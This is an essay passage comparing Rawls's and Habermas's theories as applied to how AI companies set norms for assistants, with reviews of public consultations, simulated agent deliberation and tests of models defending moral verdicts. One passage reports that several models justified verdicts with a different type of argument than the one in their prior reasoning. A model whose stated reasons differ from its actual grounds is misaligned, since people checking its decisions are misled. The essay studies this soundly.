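The last two studies make the results harder to interpret. Even when participants knew that the other members were bots, so no other person could benefit, those who chose behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. The effect disappeared when the principles were not described in words. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle put into words to reason morally about it. Participants may also have chosen to help "the players who are most disadvantaged" simply because it sounded like the right answer.

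The experiment replaced imagined choosers with real ones but included no real discourse. In every study, the other three group members were bots, and each participant chose alone. Participants could not object to one another's reasons or propose a third principle, such as that the assistant should spend equal time with everyone, which the researchers themselves list as worth testing. The follow-up question did not test Rawls's reflective equilibrium either. That requires a person to weigh rival principles against all her considered judgments, and most participants finished the first study in about eleven minutes.

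The game also suited the veil unusually well because participants' interests differed only according to their fields. Many norms for AI systems are not about dividing a benefit. Suppose a company must decide whether its assistant should keep a teenager's secrets from her parents. Choosers who do not know whether they are the parent or the teenager cannot favor themselves, but they may still disagree about what parents are entitled to know. Real parents and teenagers could at least explain what usually happens when someone tells a parent such a secret.

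### Agreement estimated by the system

An assistant often faces conflicting claims. If a tenant asks it to write a letter accusing his neighbor of theft, the tenant has a claim to its help, the neighbor has a claim not to be defamed, and the company has an interest in what its product writes. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling described alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that the principles governing AI systems must rest on fair processes and be open to public justification, according to Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026).

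On this account, a company that has thought carefully about tenants and neighbors may arrive at a good rule and still fall short, because it cannot cite a fair process behind the rule. But a "fair process" could be a real debate or an imagined choice such as the original position. Rawls's 1995 point about procedures also applies here. We need some idea of what the neighbor is entitled to before we can judge whether a process has treated her claim fairly.

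In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems themselves estimate what people would agree to. Their ideal is a fair deliberation in which people with different values arrive at principles for AI that all of them endorse. This ideal keeps one party from imposing its view on the rest, and it explains why different kinds of AI system may need different principles. The or approach is "resource-rational" because a system with limited computing resources would only approximate the ideal, trading accuracy against effort.

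For example, an AI office assistant might normally follow a fixed rule against showing one employee's calendar to another. If an employee falls ill and a colleague asks which clients were expecting her that afternoon, the rule fits badly, so the system might spend more effort considering what the sick employee, her colleague and the clients could all accept. It would probably give the colleague the clients' names but not the employee's medical appointments.

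Henselmans and colleagues call this proposal a "soft" version of Habermas's program because the system models the objections of affected people in advance. Habermas wanted the "hard" version, actual discourse with those people. Henselmans and colleagues add that the two versions are compatible. Habermas allowed people to speak for those who could not take part, and people cannot meet to discuss every request an assistant receives.

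The soft version is still monological, and a person whose interests the system misjudges may never find out. Guessing is also harder to justify here than it was for Rawls, because an assistant is usually already in conversation with the user and can ask him what he wants. The argument from limited resources is much stronger when applied to people outside the conversation, such as the neighbor accused of theft.

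It is also unclear how to check the estimates. If a system predicts that tenants and landlords would agree on some rule, a developer can test the prediction only by having some tenants and landlords discuss the rule under reasonably fair conditions. Without such tests, the claim that a quick approximation is accurate enough means only that it matches a more elaborate imagined discussion. Real discourse is therefore needed to calibrate the soft version, even if it is too slow for daily use.

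The proposal has an advantage over methods that record only people's preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ranking may show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not why. One group may think that free speech helps people find the truth, and the other that harmful speech threatens safety. The two groups could debate these reasons. The researchers list contractualist models among the approaches that could represent such reasons, but concede that these approaches are still mostly theoretical.

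### Whether a model can defend its verdicts

Habermas expected anyone who claims that a norm is right to defend the claim when challenged. Henselmans and colleagues tested whether language models can defend their moral judgments in this way. They had nine models give and justify verdicts on 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. Another model then identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and asked the critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, it might ask how likely the consequences are. The original model answered, and two models judged whether its claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

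The models generally did well, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges found at least one failure in 18.2 percent of the 6,778 scored defenses, and they agreed 89.6 percent of the time on whether a defense had failed. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. They mostly qualified their claims when questioned, which left only weak support for the original verdict, and seldom contradicted themselves.

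Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that concessions count as failures only in monological justification, where the speaker addresses nobody in particular. When someone with a stake in the decision raises an objection, conceding part of it can be a step toward agreement. A model that never conceded anything would be poorly suited to the kind of discourse Habermas described, even if it scored well.

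High scores also provide little evidence of hypothetical acceptability. The method is designed not to favor any moral theory, so two models could reach opposite verdicts and both score well. The questions come from a general list of argument types, adapted to each dilemma, not from people who would live with the decision. A patient might grant that a doctor's argument is believable, relevant and complete, and still object that it gives no weight to dying at home.

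For eight models, the researchers could also compare the justification with the reasoning produced before the verdict, although two of these models disclosed only summaries of their reasoning. Each of the eight used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning for at least 20 percent of the dilemmas. Habermas held that people who argue seriously must suppose that everyone means what they say. If a model's stated reasons are often not the ones it used, a person who refutes them may not have addressed the grounds of its decision.

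### Simulated deliberation

If one model reasoning alone is monological, developers might have several models argue with one another, or rely on the many human perspectives that a single model has absorbed. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) explores the second option and suggests that a language model might approach impartiality without a veil, reaching a "view from everywhere" by combining what people of every class, religion and nationality have written. This is closer to Habermas's alternative than to Rawls's veil, but Habermas wanted people to widen their views by correcting one another.

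Neuman presents the idea as a hypothesis and raises serious doubts about it. A model may merely average the opinions in its training text, or repeat the cautious language that its developers rewarded. In the first case, its answers would reflect something like prevailing opinion, which Habermas refused to treat as proof of validity. The training text also omits the objections that many people never write down.

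*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examined what happens when models deliberate in groups. In each of 1,980 simulations, five AI agents considered one of twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents argued for two rounds in two-thirds of the simulations and did not deliberate in the rest, which served as a baseline. They used models from five companies, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and some groups combined models from different companies. Each agent rated a list of considerations and ranked several policies at the start and end of each simulation.

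On a scale from 0 to 4 for qualities such as respect and giving reasons, the discussions averaged 2.94, close to the 2.98 for human participants in a European deliberative poll. To find out whether the agents had also reasoned together, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and the correlation between their policy rankings. They average the gap between the two correlations over all pairs, double it and subtract it from 1. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.7, the index for that pair is 0.8. If the rankings correlate at only 0.3, the index is 0. Agreement alone does not raise the score, since two people who disagree about both considerations and policies can score as high as two who agree about both.

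Human assemblies on the same topics raised this index by about 0.099 on average. The AI groups raised it by 0.029 when Flechtner instructed them in the norms of good deliberation, and by less when he did not. He reports that even the larger gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction at the level of topics. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Deliberation lowered the index on more contested questions, including health care reform in Switzerland and begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

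The agents also began with much more similar views. By one measure of the average distance between participants' answers, human groups started at 18.8 and AI groups at about 6.5. Discussion moved the humans' views slightly closer together and the agents' views slightly further apart. These results weaken the hope that a language model offers a view from everywhere, unless someone prompts it to take different standpoints. Flechtner also found that the agents rarely challenged one another's basic assumptions, which supports the worry about shared bias.

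To add the missing variety, Flechtner then grouped real participants' survey answers into five typical outlooks per topic and assigned one to each agent. In 60 simulations on three topics, the starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. The agents' agreement grew on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas in human assemblies agreement about policies grew more. The pilot was small, and Flechtner treats it as a diagnosis that needs confirmation.

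Flechtner's findings count strongly against replacing citizens with simulated groups. They count less directly against resource-rational contractualism, because a system could predict people's objections accurately even if five copies of it deliberated badly. Flechtner did not test such predictions. He cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 models with 526 human participants in 24 cases. The models averaged 0.18 on a version of the index and the humans 0.34, although more than half the models performed about as well as the humans. Newer models may do better than those in Flechtner's simulations.

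Flechtner accepts that models can aid human deliberation, including perhaps by mediating discussion among real people. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026) recommends simulations for training facilitators and for giving policy advice when time is short, in both cases to support human judgment. A good objection to a proposed rule counts even if a simulated panel raised it, but a panel's failure to raise one is weak evidence that the people the rule affects would have none.

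## AI norms put to real people, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several AI companies have asked members of the public how their systems should behave. In some exercises people voted or ranked answers alone, and in others they argued in small groups. A vote shows what people accept, but Habermas wanted to know whether their reasons survive objections, and Rawls wanted to know whether those who reject a norm have reasonable grounds.

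### Votes on a constitution

The AI company Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to help write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

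The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the country's population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, insults and rules that they could not train into a model, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

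To choose among these, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. If 90 percent of one group and 85 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.765. If everyone in one group agrees but only 60 percent of the other does, the score is 0.6. The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher. They chose this cutoff so that the public's list would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95.

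*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to call the process "a kind of rule by the majority." A product of two shares can never be larger than either share, so every statement on the list had the support of at least 72 percent of each group, and the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. But the formula protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many statements and so form their own group, which means that people who share a single objection and otherwise vote like everyone else can still be outvoted.

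Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. It more often declined to state political opinions. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. These differences fit the two lists, although Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution.

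Anthropic described the exercise as "an online deliberation process." Participants could read one another's statements, some of which may have contained reasons, but they responded by voting and did not have to explain a vote or answer an objection. The statements that the researchers supplied to start the voting included "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities." One person might reject it because he opposes special treatment for any group, and another because she expects an AI system to misjudge what those communities need. Their votes would look the same, but only her objection could be met by letting the communities describe their own needs.

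The lack of discussion matters most where principles conflict. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to settle conflicts. They acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

### Rankings with written reasons

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. The teams' methods ranged from small-group video conversations to questions that each participant answered alone. OpenAI later consulted the public directly about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

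OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

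The 80 percent figure compares people's preferences with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, a document that people can interpret in several ways. OpenAI did not ask the participants to read the document, so the figure does not mean that four out of five of them endorsed it. OpenAI notes that the model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings.

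Unlike Anthropic's participants, OpenAI's had to give reasons. These reasons helped a researcher infer that people would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which an automated analysis had missed. But the participants wrote for the company and did not debate one another. If one person defended a blunt answer about astrology as honest and another found it insulting, neither had to consider the other's argument.

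OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Its internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and acknowledged that it might have misread what they meant.

### Panels that argued

Meta used a method closer to what Habermas had in mind, holding deliberative polls on AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll from October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about chatbots, while a control group of 1,108 answered the questionnaires without deliberating. The topics included whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a machine, whether it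 should draw on their past conversations, and whether users may have romantic relationships with it.

The forum used much the same method as the Australian poll of 1999, but participants met by video, separately in each country, and software moderated instead of people. The participants did exchange reasons in their small groups.

After the discussions, more participants in every country thought AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 percent in Spain. Participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, by more than 11 percentage points in both countries, which suggests that the event did not simply win people over to AI, even though it was organized with an AI company. The views of people who had used chatbots and those who had not generally moved closer together.

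Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to the general population of each country. This seems too confident. Only 9.4 percent of the people interviewed for the first survey took part in the discussions. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in traits such as age, gender and education, but people willing to spend a weekend talking about chatbots may differ from the rest of the population in ways the weights do not capture.

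Meta and the Stanford lab held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight. The most recent forum with published results, in November 2025, was also about agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India took part, and Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta as partners. Participants again met in small groups and questioned experts. They favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to such uses if, for example, the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about it instead of guessing from location or language.

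Conditions like these are more useful to a developer than a count of people for and against, because they show what worries people. Yet Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) presents the findings as a way to understand what people expect, and lists no change to any model. In the organizers' accounts, Anthropic's exercise, in which people only voted, had the most direct effect on a model, while the forums in which people argued had the least visible effect. The Stanford lab has announced another forum for 2026 with more companies.

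### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a system that falls between voting and discussion. Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements on behalf of the group, and the system predicts how each member would rank them. The members then rate the leading drafts, criticize the winning one in writing and receive a revised version.

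The experiments involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Their opinions also moved closer together during the process, which did not happen when people exchanged views without a mediator.

The process of reaching and endorsing such a statement has some features of the kind of agreement Habermas wanted. Participants are real people who know their own circumstances. They give reasons and can object, and their objections affect the revised statement. The system resembles the referee in Rawls's original position, except that its mediation is needed because the participants differ.

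Still, the participants address the mediator, not one another. A participant who writes that sixteen-year-olds are too easily influenced does not have to defend this claim to someone who thinks the same of many adults. The system also selects the drafts it predicts will get the most support, and a draft can gain support by leaving out what people disagree about. Suppose a group is discussing whether an assistant should tell parents what their child has confided to it. Everyone might endorse the statement that children need both privacy and protection, and still disagree about what the assistant should do when a fourteen-year-old says she has started drinking.

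Habermas held that people who agree for different reasons have reached something more like a compromise. By that standard, people who endorse a drafted statement have accepted it, but whether they have also reached agreement through discourse depends on what happened beforehand. If members had to answer one another's main objections before endorsing the statement, the result would be much closer to that kind of agreement. A statement could also start a conversation, since people can see from it where they already agree.

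Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, reach a similar conclusion about a wider range of tools that summarize what a group thinks. They argue that a public has no single, existing will to measure, so every summary depends on its designers' choices. They compare good summaries to compasses that help a group find its way, and warn against treating them as binding decisions. This is sound advice for the Habermas Machine, whose participants can at least see and criticize the result. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, propose that AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. That would save people time, but it would also remove occasions for them to hear objections and change their minds.

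### A norm that most of a panel supports

Suppose a company asks a panel of 100 people to spend a weekend discussing this norm: "On contested moral questions the assistant sets out the main positions and withholds its own." At the end, 80 support it and 20 oppose it. The norm is close to what Anthropic's participants asked for when they favored balanced and impartial answers. There is also a good argument for it, since honest people disagree about euthanasia and eating meat, and an assistant that millions consult could push them all in the same direction.

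Rawls would treat the 80 votes as fairly good evidence of people's considered judgments, because the panel had time to think and heard both sides. But whether the norm is justified depends on why the other 20 refused.

Suppose 12 of them want every assistant to teach their religion's answers as the truth, even to users who reject that religion. They are not offering terms that others could accept as equals, so their refusal is unreasonable in Rawls's sense and does not count against the norm. The other eight describe a woman who asks the assistant whether her husband may forbid her to see her friends. Some people believe he may, so the assistant might list their view beside the opposite one and stop there. The eight argue that this would treat her equality as an open question.

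The eight people have accepted fair terms and found a fault in the norm, so the company should revise it. The company could define a contested question as one on which people disagree while still regarding one another as free and equal. The assistant would then withhold its opinion about eating meat, but would tell the woman that her husband has no right to cut her off from her friends. One person would have been enough to show that the norm needed changing if she had thought of the case.

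Habermas would probably welcome the revision too, but he would ask how the company arrived at it. If managers read the objection in a report and rewrote the norm themselves, they do not know whether the new wording satisfies the objectors or creates a problem for anyone else, so they should take it back to the panel. Habermas would also ask whether the 80 supporters had answered the 20 objectors or only outnumbered them.

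Even a unanimous panel would not settle the question for Habermas, because it leaves out many of the people the norm affects. If the company recruited only adults in one country, it has not heard from a fifteen-year-old who turns to the assistant because she has nobody else to ask. She might find a list of positions useless, or she might be relieved that the assistant does not preach at her. The panel can try to speak for her, but she must be able to reopen the question herself. A company's panel usually meets only once, unlike a parliament, which can revisit a law, so someone has to arrange a way for her to do that.

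Rawls and Habermas would also judge the supporters' reasons differently. One supporter may believe that only God has moral authority and that no machine should claim it, while another may be an atheist who distrusts large companies. Rawls would accept this difference, provided both also agree that an assistant should treat users with different beliefs fairly. Habermas would want them to find a reason they share. A practical reason to look for one is that the two supporters may disagree as soon as a user insists on hearing the assistant's own view.

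### A well-argued norm that most of a panel rejects

Suppose philosophers have made a strong case for another norm: "The assistant never tells a lie, even a kind one." They argue that a friend's white lie affects one friendship, but if a system tells kind lies to millions of people, none of them can trust anything comforting it says. A panel still rejects the norm by 70 to 30, also an invented figure. Many of the 70 are thinking of a man with dementia who asks every evening when his late wife will be home. They think it would be cruel to tell him each time that she is dead.

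The principle conflicts with a judgment that people have thought about carefully, and in Rawls's reflective equilibrium either may give way. The philosophers should first find out whether the 70 considered the effect on everyone else's trust. If they did not, they may change their minds when they hear the argument. If they did, the philosophers have a reason to revise the norm, perhaps by letting the assistant avoid the question and ask the man about his wife. Rawls gave philosophers no more authority than other citizens, so they cannot dismiss the panel for lack of expertise. But the panel's vote alone does not refute the argument, and the company could reasonably keep the norm while it looks for a better one.

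Habermas would give the refusal a more definite role. In his view, anyone who claims that the norm is right also claims that everyone affected could accept it, and 70 people have just given a reason why they do not. The company may not treat the norm as justified until someone has answered their objection. If it withstands the reply, the norm is invalid, even if the norm seemed convincing in a seminar.

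The panel's vote does not justify kind lies either. A rule that permits them must also be acceptable to the people the assistant would deceive, and the man with dementia did not take part. His family and nurses can speak for him, but they may have their own reasons for keeping him calm in the evenings. People in the early stages of the illness would be better advocates, since they can still say how they would want an assistant to answer them later.

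The company has to program some answer while the argument continues. Rawls's theory gives it more reason to rely on its best argument, while Habermas's makes it more urgent to hear from the people who objected. The company could do both by adopting a provisional rule and setting a date to review it.

### The company's control over questions and answers

So far the imagined company has asked a sensible question and taken the answer seriously, but real companies decide whether to do either. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, and OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the topics of the 2025 forum as "complex questions the AI industry is considering." One question at the 2024 forum, quoted in the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), was how agents should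 "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users," a wording that presupposes that agents should provide them.

Somebody has to prepare an agenda, and the Stanford forums had outsiders check the briefing materials. But under the rules of discourse that Habermas adopted, any participant may question any assertion and introduce a new one. A participant who does not want personalized agents can say so in a small group, but she has no good way to record that view on a questionnaire about how to personalize them. Rawls's theory supports a more limited objection. He asked whether a conception of justice could answer the whole range of basic political questions, so a company that consults the public only about its assistant's tone gains no support for its rules on political persuasion.

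The companies also decide what to do with the answers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* makes this criticism of Claude's constitution, which Anthropic rewrote in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company wanted to teach the model how to think and not only what to do. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* gives the document's answer to who decides as "Anthropic decides," and adds that so comprehensive a document appears to resolve questions that should remain open to public deliberation. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker. A company that published nothing would settle the same questions in private, while a published rule gives critics something definite to attack. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* claims this advantage for its own document.

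A company may have good reasons to disregard what people prefer. OpenAI's reviewers worried that more permissive rules might enable mass manipulation, a danger that participants could hardly assess when judging single conversations. On Rawls's view, departing from a panel's verdict is not wrong in itself, since a panel can be mistaken. But the company needs reasons that users could accept as free and equal persons, not just for lack of a better assistant. If it ignores a reasonable objection to protect its profits, it cannot claim that the norm is justified to the people who objected.

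Habermas would be stricter. The participants in OpenAI's survey could have heard the worry about manipulation and responded to it. Some might have changed their minds, and others might have suggested a narrower rule. A company that makes the final decision and does not have to explain it is collecting information, much as a market researcher does. The information may improve the product, but the company cannot present it as the public's agreement.

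Fishkin said the 2025 forum was "building trust" as well as better technology. Trust is desirable if the systems deserve it, but people may trust a company more simply because it asked for their opinion, even if it then changes nothing. Habermas's 1995 point about stability, that people need to be convinced a norm is right, applies here too. Learning that the company consulted someone does not convince them of that.

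Some of these problems would be smaller if a company did not run the process. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Smaller public bodies have already used assemblies for questions within their own powers. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to advise the county on its use of AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Residents who think the county has ignored this advice can vote against its elected leaders, while a chatbot's users can only complain to the company or stop using it.

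### The philosopher's part in citizen deliberation

Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, argues that philosophers still have a role when citizens decide on norms. He thinks they should formulate and defend democratic principles before a participation platform opens, so that engineers and social scientists have a standard to work to. He is skeptical of philosophers who act as public intellectuals and comment on everything. Reber is a research director of Democratic Commons, a project that studies how language models could assist citizen participation by moderating debates, translating, summarizing, facilitating discussion and helping people write.

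Reber proposes five principles: participation, political and ethical pluralism, responsibility, deliberation, and the fair treatment of agreements and disagreements. He divides them into 19 indicators. Some concern the participants, such as whether they justify their claims and whether their positions change. The project also turns the indicators into questions about the software, such as whether a model gives some ideas more space than others in a summary or moderates some groups more severely.

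By these indicators, Anthropic's exercise does well on equal participation, since everyone could vote and propose statements, but poorly on justification. OpenAI's participants justified their rankings, but nobody responded to their reasons. Reber calls most existing platforms an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys. He also criticizes deliberative polls, because their participants do not write proposals together. This criticism is too harsh on the Stanford forums, where people discussed reasons at length, but he is right that they could choose only among proposals that others had written.

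Reber's division of labor looks like Habermas's, with philosophers describing a fair procedure and citizens settling the questions. But his principles have moral content, as Rawls said the principles of any fair procedure must. Requiring ethical pluralism on a platform means rejecting the belief that only one moral view deserves a hearing. Reber acknowledges that political philosophy supplies norms, and says that philosophers may need to revise them after studying how they work in practice.

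Citizens would then enter a debate whose rules a philosopher has already justified, which is what Habermas objected to in Rawls. The problem is less serious here, because a platform's rules are easier to change than a constitution. Participants also have a check on the philosopher, because one of Reber's indicators is whether they recognize the resulting agreements and disagreements as legitimate. If many of them do not, the principles may be at fault as well as the software.
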